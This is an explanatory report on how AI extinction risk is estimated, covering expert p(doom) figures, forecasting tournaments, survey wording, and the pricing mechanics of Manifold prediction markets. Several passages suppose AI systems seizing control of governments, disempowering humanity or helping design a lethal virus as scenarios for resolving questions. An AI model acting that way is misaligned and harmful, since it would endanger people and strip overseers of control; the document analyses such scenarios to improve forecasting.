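# Prediction markets, forecasting platforms and expert surveys as measures of AI extinction risk

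## What is being estimated, and who produces the estimates

An estimate of AI extinction risk is a probability that artificial intelligence will cause the death of all or nearly all humans by a stated date. Researchers, traders, amateur forecasters and expert panels have produced estimates ranging from well under 1% to near certainty. People in the field often call their own estimate a p(doom), short for "probability of doom". L'Express' *La probabilité que l’IA détruise l’humanité* traces the term to a Boston programmer in 2009 and credits the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with spreading it. Few people outside AI research and forecasting took an interest in such numbers until September 2026.

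On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post soon had more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), replied that Coxon was right and gave his own estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

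Hubinger was giving his own view, not a company estimate, and he later called the risk from present models low, as Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* noted. Several journalists then combined the two posts. Coxon's sentence gave a deadline, the end of the decade, but no percentage, while Hubinger's gave a percentage and a deadline of about September 2036. The summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* put the 10% in "this decade". The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) moved the deadline to 2030 and credited the forecast to a "whistleblower". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger correctly but also wrote 2030 a few lines later. These articles made Hubinger's forecast more urgent by moving its deadline forward about six years.

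Reporters have collected many other estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, told the BBC that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". In NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* he also calls it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, and says that nobody knows how to give a sensible figure. A month earlier he had given CNN a range of 10% to 20% and described all such numbers as gut feeling. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists Elon Musk at around 20%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10% to 25%, and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, gave no percentage and said only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

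These people were answering different questions. Scribner points out that some use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Amodei's 25%, as Axios reports it, was for things going "really, really badly", which includes more than extinction. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, compared Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers and found the two close, but the researchers were answering about extinction or similarly severe outcomes, without his ten-year limit. It is also unclear how literally to take the figures. Axios suggests that inside an AI laboratory, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. If so, someone who says 10% and someone who says 20% may hold much the same view.

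### Probability for an event that can happen only once

The columnist Tim Harford asked in the Financial Times on 23 September what a sensible estimate of AI extinction risk would look like. Many other risks are easy to estimate, and HuffPost Greece's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη θα μας αφανίσει;* works through two of them. A ticket in the British National Lottery wins a prize about once in 4.9 draws, so its probability of losing is 79.6%, which can be calculated from the rules of the game. Road crashes kill more than a million of the world's eight billion people each year, so counting deaths gives a yearly risk of roughly 0.01% for the average person. Neither method works for extinction by AI, because there are no rules to calculate the probability from and no past cases to count.

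A probability of extinction is a degree of belief. A person who sincerely puts extinction at 10% thinks it exactly as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn in which 10 of the 100 balls are red. The number reflects what that person knows and how they weigh it, so two people can give different numbers without either having made a mistake in arithmetic. But each person's estimates must be consistent. Someone who gives 10% for the next decade must give at least 10% for extinction by 2100, because the longer period contains the shorter one.

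Most people who estimate risks for a living start from a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the one at hand. A car insurer, for example, looks at the accidents of similar drivers in the same city. In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rank reference classes by how well they predict new cases. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. The insurer's estimate might shift by a fifth depending on which accidents it includes, which is accurate enough for selling insurance. Political events are harder to estimate, though the psychologist Philip Tetlock has argued that even a Greek exit from the euro, which no country had ever tried to leave, belongs to wider classes such as failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements.

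People have tried to estimate the risk of AI extinction by comparing it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these bears on the main sources of uncertainty, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. They conclude that governments should not base policy on the resulting numbers. The one threat to human survival for which they accept such estimates is a large asteroid impact, because it involves a purely physical system that astronomers can model reliably.

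Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events with a constant but unknown yearly chance, shows how much an estimate can depend on the choice of past cases. After *n* years without the event, the rule gives the chance of at least one occurrence in the next *m* years as *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). If the count starts with the first *Homo sapiens*, some 300,000 years ago, the chance of extinction in the coming decade is 10/300,011, or about 0.003%. If it starts in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College gave artificial intelligence its name, the chance is 10/81, or about 12%, which is close to Hubinger's figure only by coincidence. If it starts with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the chance is 10/15, or 67%. All three counts contain zero extinctions, so the results differ only because of the starting year.

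The absence of past human extinctions is also arguably weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone alive to check will find none, whether the past risk was tiny or large.

### Resolution, calibration and superforecasters

If no past frequency can supply a probability of AI extinction, we can still ask whether the person estimating it tends to be right about other things. Harford recounts that Tetlock had noticed expert commentators were often extremely vague and hardly anyone held them to account. To test their accuracy, Tetlock tied each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and waited for the outcome.

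The question "Will it rain in Dublin tomorrow?" could lead to disagreement about whether drizzle counts, so a clearer version is "Will the gauge at Dublin Airport collect at least one millimetre between midnight and midnight?" A question's resolution is the ruling on how it turned out, made under criteria written in advance. A question about extinction can also have clear criteria, but people can only ever see it resolve "no", because nobody would be left to see a "yes".

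A forecaster's calibration is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, and it can be judged once many questions have resolved. If a weather forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain on 100 days, it should have rained on about 30 of them, and anything from 25 to 35 is ordinary luck. Rain on 60 would mean that the forecaster's 30% forecasts were much too low. Good forecasters are not only calibrated but can also tell wet days from dry ones in advance. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

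Checking whether small probabilities are well calibrated takes a long record of resolved forecasts. If a forecaster correctly gives 1% to each of 100 unrelated events, one should happen on average, but there is a 37% chance that none will. Even if the true chance of each event were 3%, none would happen about one time in twenty. There is no such record for AI extinction, and only a thin one for milder questions about advanced AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed forecasts of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work, and found that this field also lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check anyone's calibration.

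Superforecasters have the best records on ordinary questions. Tetlock and his colleagues gave the name to the top performers in forecasting tournaments that United States intelligence agencies funded from 2011, in which thousands of volunteers put probabilities on elections, conflicts and economic figures. The original group was roughly the top 2%, so the Irish Times understates their record when it describes superforecasters as better than average. But most of their questions resolved within about a year, and nobody has been able to observe whether that kind of skill carries over to an unprecedented event decades away.

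### Who answers, and what they gain by being right

Hubinger had nothing to gain from being accurate. Critics suspected another motive, because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing and alarming claims attract attention. Coxon had denied in advance that his warning was a marketing stunt. Outsiders cannot determine a speaker's motives, but they can use estimates from four kinds of source, each of which follows a procedure with known participants, a written question and known rewards.

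- **Prediction markets.** On Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi, anyone who meets the site's rules can trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, and a trader who judges the chance better than the current price makes a profit, in play money on Manifold and real money on the other two.
- **Forecasting platforms.** On Metaculus, volunteers state probabilities for questions with written criteria, without betting, and those who prove accurate earn a better score, some standing among their peers and occasionally a prize.
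- **Surveys.** Researchers send a questionnaire to a defined population, such as people who have published at machine learning conferences or a sample of the public, who usually answer once about how likely AI is to cause extinction or something comparably bad, and who gain nothing by being right.
- **Structured elicitation.** Organisers recruit a panel of specialists, superforecasters or both, who forecast precisely worded questions, give their reasons and often revise after reading one another's, usually for a fee and sometimes for a bonus that depends on accuracy.

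Groups of forecasters can still disagree widely after a careful procedure. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran a structured tournament with 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters. The participants answered the same question about AI extinction by 2100 and had months to debate it. The superforecasters' median estimate was 0.38%, while the AI experts' was 3%.

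The experts' estimate of the risk, 3%, is about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. With eight billion people alive, the superforecasters' figure amounts to about 30 million expected deaths and the experts' to 240 million, so a government could reasonably treat the two as different problems. Reaching 2100 without AI having killed everyone would hardly help to choose between them, because the superforecasters gave that outcome 99.62% and the experts gave it 97%. An observer who began with even odds on which group was right would end at 50.7% to 49.3% in favour of the superforecasters. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher interviewed by The Irish Times, thinks the superforecasters are probably nearer the truth but takes the wide scatter of such predictions as a sign that everyone is clueless.

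Anyone producing or judging an estimate of AI extinction risk first has to establish which event, cause and deadline it refers to, since it means little without them. The next step is to look at market prices, along with bets and interest rates that might reveal what people expect while they can still collect the money. The Metaculus forecast, surveys of researchers and the public, and panels come after that, and each combines many opinions into a single figure in a different way. Forecasts of smaller and nearer events follow, and these can be checked. It makes sense to compare the estimates, and to decide how far to trust the people behind them, only when all the estimates refer to the same event over the same period.

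## Fixing the event, the cause and the deadline

Hubinger's forecast, that AI kills all humans within the next decade, has an event, a cause and a deadline. Two people could still disagree about whether it had come true. For example, a terrorist might release a virus that an AI model helped to design, and the virus might kill everyone except a few hundred people at research stations in Antarctica.

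Anyone writing a question about AI extinction risk has to decide how many people must die, how quickly, by what date, what part AI must have played, and whether to assume that advanced AI gets built. The main sources made different choices. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world population to below 5,000 people, and *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) used the same definition in interviews with experts about warning signs. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute's newer panel gave forecasts in May and June 2026 on the deaths of a tenth of humanity. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports the 2023 survey run for the research group AI Impacts, covered disempowerment as well as death. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) links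 several questions about global catastrophes, including one about a 95% fall in population. A Manifold market has the loosest wording, and it had 814 traders when Accrue's *Manifold Creator* listed it.

| Source | Event | Period and deadline | Part played by AI | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, extinction: McCaslin and colleagues | "reduction of the global population to less than 5000" | At any time before the deadline (2030, 2050 or 2100) | "direct or proximate cause" | None |
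| 2022 tournament, catastrophe | More than 10% of humans die | Within five years, by 2030, 2050 or 2100 | AI causes the deaths | None |
| 2026 panel: Forecasting Research Institute | "more than 10% of the people alive at the start" die | Within five years, by 2030, 2050 or 2100 | "directly caused by AI" | Slow or rapid AI progress by 2030 |
| AI Impacts survey, extinction: Grace and colleagues | "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | None in two versions, "within the next 100 years" in one | "future AI advances" in two versions, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in one | None |
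| AI Impacts survey, overall impact: Grace and colleagues | "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | "in the long run" | Overall impact of machines that outdo human workers at every task | Such machines will exist |
| Metaculus | "reduce the human population by 95% or more" | Within 25 years, including a fall of at least 10% within five | "artificial intelligence catastrophe" | An AI catastrophe occurs |
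| Manifold, as listed by Accrue | "wipe out humanity" | "before the year 2100" | "Will AI…" | None |

### How many deaths, and how fast

Forecasters treat a catastrophe that kills 10% of people, one that kills 95%, and one that leaves fewer than 5,000 alive as very different outcomes. With eight billion people alive, the first would kill 800 million and the second would leave 400 million survivors. The third is the tournament's threshold. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (lbiii, 2024) is a Metaculus question that uses the same threshold. An undated copy of a related Metaculus question shows a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million.

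If the threshold were zero, a single survivor would mean that extinction had not occurred, which is one reason to set it higher. But any higher threshold treats some similar outcomes differently. Under the tournament's rule, 4,000 survivors count as extinction and 8,000 do not, though both groups would face much the same task of rebuilding. Some of the tournament's teams thought extinction unlikely partly because uncontacted peoples, whom they estimated at about ten thousand, would keep the population above the threshold. On Manifold, whoever resolves the "wipe out humanity" market would have to decide whether 4,000 survivors counted. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists other markets with stricter titles. "Kills everyone" allows no survivors, and "all biological life on Earth" includes bacteria.

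The five-year limit keeps ordinary population change from counting as a catastrophe, but the number of extra deaths needed depends on whether the threshold measures deaths or a fall in population. In normal times about 60 million people die each year and 130 million are born. The 2026 panel's wording counts deaths among people alive at the start. Read literally, it includes some 300 million ordinary deaths over five years, so about 500 million extra deaths would be enough to reach 800 million. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (Tamay, 2022) defines a catastrophe for Metaculus's Ragnarök questions as a 10% reduction in population, which would take about 1.15 billion extra deaths if births carried on as usual. A disaster that killed 700 million people would therefore meet the panel's threshold but not the Metaculus one.

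A slow decline can fall outside the Metaculus definition. Suppose that people came to prefer AI companions to having children, and the population shrank by 2% a year. It would fall by 9.6% in each five-year period, just short of the threshold for a catastrophe. After a century only 1.1 billion people would remain, 87% fewer than today. The tournament's extinction question would not resolve "yes" either, because the population would still be far above 5,000 in 2100.

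Some studies use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts judged an outcome to be catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. A computer failure that cost more than $100 billion but hurt nobody could therefore qualify. The experts' probabilities of catastrophe over five years were above 10% for 18 of the 24 kinds of risk, but we can infer very little about extinction from them.

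### The deadline

"Before 2100" ends on 31 December 2099, but some readers will take "by 2100" to include the year 2100. That difference hardly matters for a forecast over seven decades. Leaving out the deadline matters more, because extinction in any later century then counts. Grace and colleagues gave some researchers a version of the question limited to the next 100 years (to 2123 for those answering in 2023) and others a version with no limit. The median answer was 5% for both versions. The researchers may have expected nearly all the danger to come this century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

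Question writers must also decide which event has to happen by the deadline. If AI systems seized control in 2095 and the last person died in 2110, a question about extinction by 2100 would resolve "no", even though humanity had already lost its chance to prevent it. Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022) dates extinction by the death of the last human. That date is clear, but people deciding what to do about AI might care more about when it became too late to prevent extinction.

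### What counts as caused by AI

In the tournament, extinction counted as due to AI if AI was its direct or proximate cause. McCaslin and colleagues explain that this includes any event that would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, "but for" the substantial involvement of AI in the year before the event. Lawyers use a similar test to decide whether one person's act caused another's injury.

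Suppose an AI model gives a small group essential help in designing a virus in January 2040, and the group spends fifteen months making it before releasing it in April 2041. Unless AI also played a substantial part in the manufacture, the resulting deaths would not count, because the model's help came too early for the one-year limit. They would count if the group had made the virus in half the time.

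Manifold users have written opposite rules for this case. In *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible*, the developer of a system that people used as a tool is still responsible, unless the system's role was trivial. In *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?*, deaths from human decisions that AI only assisted do not count. The 2026 panel's phrase "directly caused by AI" could include or exclude this case, since the group's decision to release the virus came between the AI's work and the deaths. A related Metaculus question requires "an artificial intelligence failure-mode", and a model that gave murderers accurate instructions may not have failed in the ordinary sense.

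Nuclear war raises different problems. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight for American missiles, and the officer on duty judged it a false alarm. If a future system made a similar error and launched missiles by itself, it would be the direct cause and would plainly have failed. Yet the rogue-AI market excludes incidents in which the operators knew of the risk and ignored it, which might well describe anyone who automated a launch. If the system only raised the alarm and a president ordered the launch, the "but for" test would still be met, but the "directly" requirement probably would not. People would also dispute whether software following rules that engineers wrote by hand counts as AI. The Ragnarök series covers nuclear war separately, so one war could fit both categories.

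The "but for" test becomes easier to pass as AI spreads. If every laboratory and defence ministry depends on AI, somebody could call it essential to almost any man-made disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's panellists disagreed about this. Those who attributed a larger share of catastrophic risk to AI argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it was hard to imagine. Others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial in their own right. Two panellists could therefore expect the same disasters but report different probabilities of an AI catastrophe.

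Naming a particular cause can also make survey answers logically inconsistent. Grace and colleagues found a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances", but 10% when the stated cause was human inability to control advanced AI. Failing to control AI is only one way AI advances could lead to that outcome, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first. Different researchers answered each version, but a concrete mechanism may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

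Leaving the cause out of a question avoids the need to decide what caused the extinction. Metaculus' *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* covers extinction from any cause, so a forecaster's answer is an upper limit on their probability of extinction from AI over the same period.

### Losing control without dying

If AI systems took permanent control of every government, army and economy but kept everyone alive and well fed, the answer would be "no" under every wording based on deaths or population. The AI Impacts phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers this case most clearly. AI Impacts also asked respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes, and they had to decide for themselves whether this case was "extremely bad". They could reasonably have put it there or under "on balance bad", which comes just before "extremely bad" in the list reproduced in Manifold (2024).

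A question that covers only extinction misses much of what people fear. The philosopher Hilary Greaves writes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that analysts of existential risk are at least as concerned about outcomes that are similarly bad but do not involve extinction. The definitions she examines depend on how much value, or how much of humanity's potential, the event would destroy. These definitions are closer to what people fear, but nobody can measure lost potential the way they can count survivors, and people have struggled to write satisfactory resolution criteria for an unrecoverable dystopia.

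Smaller losses of control are easier to define. One question from McCaslin and colleagues resolves "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in some country prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year. Officials and journalists could check either event, but not whether a loss of control was permanent, because that depends on everything that happens afterwards.

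### Questions that assume advanced AI

Before asking about "extremely bad" outcomes, Grace and colleagues told researchers to assume that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers would exist at some point. This conditional question excludes the possibility that nobody builds such machines. Extinction by AI is much less likely without them, so the assumption raises the answer.

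Take someone who gives a 60% chance that these machines will exist well before 2100. She puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% if they do and 0.1% if they do not. Her unconditional probability is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each world is:

0.60 × 5% + 0.40 × 0.1% = 3.04%

A newspaper that reported her 5% as the risk of extinction would overstate her estimate of that risk by almost two thirds, because the 5% assumes that the machines arrive and she is not certain they will. The date of arrival also matters. Machines built in 2035 would have 65 years to cause extinction by 2100, compared with five years for machines built in 2095.

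The 2026 panel made forecasts for two such worlds. In the slow one, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow world and 10% in the rapid one. The 10% is the probability that a tenth of humanity dies by 2100 if progress is rapid, so it doesn't measure the same thing as Hubinger's similar figure. If the slow and rapid worlds were the only possibilities, a forecaster who agreed with both of the panel's figures and gave the rapid world a 30% chance would put the unconditional probability at 4.4%.

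The Metaculus question about a 95% fall in population is easy to misread because it applies only if an AI catastrophe has occurred. An undated copy of the question shows a community prediction of 45%. Someone who accepted that figure and gave an AI catastrophe a 4% chance would put the probability of AI nearly wiping out humanity at 1.8%.

### Rewriting "Will AI doom us?"

The question writers who worked with McCaslin and colleagues drafted several versions of each question. They then looked for false positives, events that would resolve it "yes" against the spirit of the question, and false negatives, events that would wrongly resolve it "no". "Will AI doom us?" needs the same treatment, starting with "us". Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct level of AI risk for us to assess in 2023?* counts non-biological successors as human if biological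 humans voluntarily turned into them. Without a rule like that, a world in which everyone had happily moved into a computer would count as extinction. "Doom" can mean a population below 5,000, and the cause needs a time limit long enough to include the virus that took fifteen months to make. One possible result is:

> Will fewer than 5,000 humans be alive at any moment between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2099, as a result of AI? "Humans" includes anyone who has voluntarily changed their body or moved to a non-biological one. "AI" means software that learned to do its task mainly from data. A fall below 5,000 is a result of AI if, within the ten years before it, an AI system took an action, gave advice or supplied a design without which the population would very probably have stayed at 5,000 or more. This applies whether or not a person was directing the system. The question is not conditional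 on anyone building a particular kind of AI.

Two strangers who knew all the facts should now agree on most of the hard cases. If the virus reduces the population to 4,000 within a few years of its release, the answer is "yes". If a warning system with hand-written rules starts a nuclear war and no other AI contributes, the answer is "no", however few people survive. The strangers might still disagree about "very probably", because they would have to judge what would have happened without the AI.

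The new question has false positives. If an asteroid wiped out humanity because an AI system gave faulty instructions for deflecting it, the extinction would count as a result of AI, though few people would say AI had doomed us. The false negatives are more serious. The answer would be "no" if AI killed 95% of humanity, if machines kept 8,000 people in an enclosure, or if the killing began in January 2100. It would also be "no" if everyone survived under permanent AI control, so someone who expected that outcome could honestly answer 1%.

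## Reading a market price on human extinction

On 12 June 2026, the price on Manifold's question "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100" was 14%, according to the market tracker Accrue. If the question were about an election, a reader could take 14% as the estimate of people who stood to lose by being wrong. Whether a reader can interpret the extinction price the same way depends on how trades set the price and what traders stand to gain.

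In a yes-or-no question on Manifold, a YES share pays one mana (the site's play money) if the event happens, and a NO share pays one mana if it does not. Someone who pays 0.14 mana for a YES share will break even on average if the event has a 14% chance. Traders who think the chance is higher should buy YES, which raises the price, and those who think it is lower should buy NO. Manifold gives each new user 1,000 mana and sells more, but users cannot turn mana into cash. Manifold's *Community FAQ* (2022) says the site uses play money because gambling laws restrict real-money markets.

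### How a trade moves the price

A trader on Manifold first buys from any users who have left open orders at a fixed price. After that the trader buys from an automated market maker, a program that always offers shares at a price set by a formula. Manifold's *Maniswap* gives the formula in its simplest form. The market maker holds a pool of *y* YES shares and *n* NO shares, and the price of YES, which the site displays as the probability, is

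P = *n* / (*y* + *n*)

When someone buys, the market maker turns their mana into equal numbers of YES and NO shares. This carries no risk for the market maker, because one YES share and one NO share together always pay one mana. It adds all the new shares to the pool, then gives the trader enough shares of the kind they are buying to return *y* × *n* to its value before the trade.

Suppose the pool behind an extinction question holds 860 YES shares and 140 NO shares. The price of YES is 140/1,000, or 14%, and the product of the two share counts is 120,400. A worried user spends 100 mana on YES, which adds 100 shares of each kind to the pool, bringing it to 960 YES and 240 NO. The user then receives enough YES shares to return the product to 120,400. This leaves 501.7 YES shares in the pool, so the user gets 458.3, and the price rises to 240/741.7, or 32%.

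Another user thinks 14% was right. To bring the price back, she has to spend 358 mana on NO, which buys her 458.3 NO shares. If humanity survives to 2100, she makes a profit of 100 mana, but her 358 mana will have been locked up for more than seventy years. In other betting systems too, people who want to lower the price of an unlikely event need much more capital than people who want to raise it, since a NO share must cost 0.86 whenever a YES share costs 0.14.

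Manifold's actual questions use a slightly more general rule. As Manifold's *Guide to Market Types* explains, the market maker keeps a weighted geometric mean of the two share counts constant, with weights that come from the creator's opening probability. If *w* is the weight on YES, the quantity held constant is *y*^*w* × *n*^(1−*w*), and the price becomes

P = *wn* / (*wn* + (1 − *w*)*y*)

When *w* is one half, this reduces to the simple formula. When *w* is 10%, a question can open at 10% with equal numbers of yes and no shares in the pool. Yes-or-no questions still worked this way in October 2025, when a user proposal, *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025), described how the site adjusts *w* if someone later adds mana to the pool. A single trade moves the price less in a bigger pool.

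### Who decides what happened

On Manifold, the user who writes a question also resolves it, and may use their own judgement. Manifold says moderators overturn a resolution only in exceptional cases. Only moderators or staff can cancel a question by resolving it "N/A", which returns everyone's stakes and takes back any profit that traders made by selling early. Manifold was more relaxed in 2022, when it said that "Nothing" would happen if a creator resolved a market wrongly. At its launch, it had conceded that a creator could be dishonest.

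Traders who suspect that a question's creator will resolve it falsely will bet on the creator's honesty as well as on the event. This happened in May 2023 on a question about AI extinction risk. A Manifold user called Quinesweeper asked whether another well-recognised statement on AI risk would appear by the end of the month. The question opened at 50%, and traders with no evidence of one soon took it down to 10%. The next day Quinesweeper bought YES. This was the first question he had written, and other users feared that he meant to buy cheap shares and then resolve it "yes" whatever happened. Manifold's staff promised to correct a false resolution so that people could bet on what they believed.

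Suspicion of this kind can raise a price substantially. Suppose a trader thinks the statement has a 10% chance of appearing, and that if it does not appear, there is a 20% chance the creator will cheat by resolving the market YES. A YES share is then worth 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20, or 0.28 mana, to that trader. If the market trades at that price, anyone who reads it as the probability of the statement appearing will get 28%, almost three times the trader's own estimate.

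Quinesweeper, the market's creator, was buying because he knew that the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, was gathering signatures for a one-sentence warning that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He was not planning a fraud. Several other people who had seen or heard of the text were also buying, and some agreed not to push the price above 55% so that they could keep buying cheaply. A leading trader on the site was 95% sure that somebody had inside information, but he doubted the release date, bought NO and lost. On the last day Katja Grace, who runs the AI Impacts surveys and had signed the statement, waited for it to go online and then raised the price from 59% to 92%. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* argues that insider trading hurts traders but helps anyone who only wants the information. That is broadly what happened here, though for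 several days outsiders could not tell whether Quinesweeper's purchases meant that he knew something or planned to cheat.

A question's creator may also die before the deadline. One creator told users that his next of kin would take over his question if he died, and that it would probably never resolve if everyone died. Kendiukhov lists a market on whether an AI that wiped out humanity would then resolve the relevant markets correctly.

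### What the shares are worth to someone who hopes to collect

A trader who cares only about mana she will be alive to spend gets no value from holding a YES share on human extinction until the end, because she will be dead if it pays. This is true whether she puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% or 90%. If everyone on the site thought this way, nobody would buy YES to keep, and anyone who already owned some would gain by selling it at any price above zero.

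There are a few odd exceptions. Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030* counts only biological humans, and its creator notes that people who bought YES could still collect if everyone had moved into a computer by then. The problem also affects markets on smaller death tolls. In a comment on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, Yudkowsky wrote that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone. A YES share could pay out only in the much narrower case where AI kills about half a billion people and Manifold is still running.

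So far it looks as if the price should fall almost to zero. But the price falls only if people buy NO, and they then have to wait for their money. If a trader can earn interest at a yearly rate *r* elsewhere, one mana grows to (1 + *r*)^*T* mana in *T* years. A NO share that pays one mana after *T* years is therefore worth at most

(1 + *r*)^−*T*

today, even if extinction is impossible. Nobody gains by buying NO at a higher price than that, so YES can stand as high as

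1 − (1 + *r*)^−*T*

before anyone has a financial reason to push it down. At 5% interest, this ceiling is about 18% for a question that pays in 4 years and 97% for one that pays in 74 years, which is roughly the wait until 2100.

The trader's own estimate of extinction risk, *p*, makes no difference to this calculation. A mana invested elsewhere is worth (1 − *p*)(1 + *r*)^*T* to her on average, because she can enjoy it only if she survives. If the price of YES is *q*, a mana spent on NO shares at 1 − *q* is worth (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). The factor (1 − *p*) cancels out, so her decision depends only on the price, the interest rate and the wait. On a 2100 question at 5% interest, a self-interested trader who means to hold her shares to the end has no reason to buy YES or NO while the price of YES is between zero and 97%. The price could stay at 14% for years whether all such traders believed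 extinction impossible or likely.

A trader who expects other users to become more worried might still buy YES at 14%, hoping to sell at 20%. But this is a bet on future opinion, and later buyers would also have to resell to profit.

The right value for *r* may be far above 5%. A successful trader can earn more from short questions than from bank interest. One user commenting on Manifold's *New financial system* (2026) reported making about 4,000 mana a month on a net worth of around 121,000, or roughly 40% a year even without compounding. At that rate, the ceiling on a four-year question is 74%. The chance that Manifold closes before the deadline also raises the ceiling. At 5% interest, a 2% risk of closure each year would raise it from 18% to 24% over four years.

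Experienced users know that a long wait for resolution distorts prices. In *Zvi's Manifold Markets House Rules*, Zvi reserves the right to resolve his own long-running questions early once they pass 90% or drop below 10%, if he agrees with the market and thinks the remaining gap "mostly reflects Manifold interest rates". *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) likewise reports a user's discovery that prices do not easily get close to 100%.

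### Interest and loans

A site could compensate traders for waiting by paying interest on their shares. If every holding grew at a rate *i* each year, a NO share would be worth up to ((1 + *i*)/(1 + *r*))^*T*. When *i* equals *r*, this is one mana however long the wait, and the ceiling on YES drops to zero. If a trader could make 20% a year elsewhere, 5% interest would lower the ceiling on a four-year question only from 52% to 41%.

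In January 2026, Manifold began paying 5% annual interest on open positions, but it soon stopped. Users had been creating fake markets to collect the interest, and the company thought the payments were less necessary because it had brought back daily loans.

Those loans let traders borrow mana against shares they hold. According to the April 2026 copy of its rules, Manifold lends every user between 1% and 3% of the value of their positions each day, interest-free, and takes the loan back when the question resolves. Paying subscribers can also borrow on demand at 0.03% a day, which compounds to about 11.6% a year. A non-subscriber's total loans cannot exceed their equity (the value of their positions minus what they owe), and their loans on a single question cannot exceed 5% of it. Users can borrow only against questions that have more than ten traders and count towards the site's rankings.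 Moderators can remove a question from the rankings for reasons listed in Manifold's *Guidance for running a market*, such as being about Manifold itself or depending on pure chance.

A loan helps much less on a long question than on a short one. Suppose a trader could borrow back 90% of her stake at once, free of interest, and repay it at the end. If money elsewhere earned 5% a year, the loan would lower the ceiling on a four-year question from 18% to about 2%, but on a 74-year question only from 97% to 78%. The other 10% of her stake would be locked up for 74 years, in which each mana could have grown to 37 elsewhere. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* argues more generally that a bettor always pays more at the start than the site lends back, and pays it sooner, whereas paying interest on the stake can keep a fair bet fair.

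In practice, a patient trader may do better than this. One user calculated that daily loans could now return the whole stake in a 50-year market within about 100 days. Another replied that total borrowing is limited, so a sensible trader would use it on questions that pay off sooner. A third had already reached his limit, with 126,000 mana of loans, and complained that he had nothing left to invest in a three-year market offering more than 5%. A proposal called *Manifold should lean into the loans* would let people borrow against the full value of their positions, including gains they have not yet cashed in. For now, a NO share on extinction by 2100 takes up borrowing that its owner could have used on shorter-term questions.

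### The prices, and whether they agree

The figures for Manifold's main questions on AI extinction were as follows. Those for 2040 and 2100 come from copies of Accrue's pages saved in June 2026. The others come from an undated comparison that seems to be from early 2025, and they may well have changed since.

| Will AI wipe out humanity… | Price of YES | Traders | Volume (mana) | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
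| Before 2030, paying after the deadline | 5% | — | — | Undated, about early 2025 |
| Before 2030, with cancellation planned for 2027 | 13% | — | — | Undated, about early 2025 |
| Before 2040 | 8% | 476 | 1.7 million | 10 June 2026 |
| Before 2060, 2080, 2100 or 2150 | 12% to 13% each | — | — | Undated, about early 2025 |
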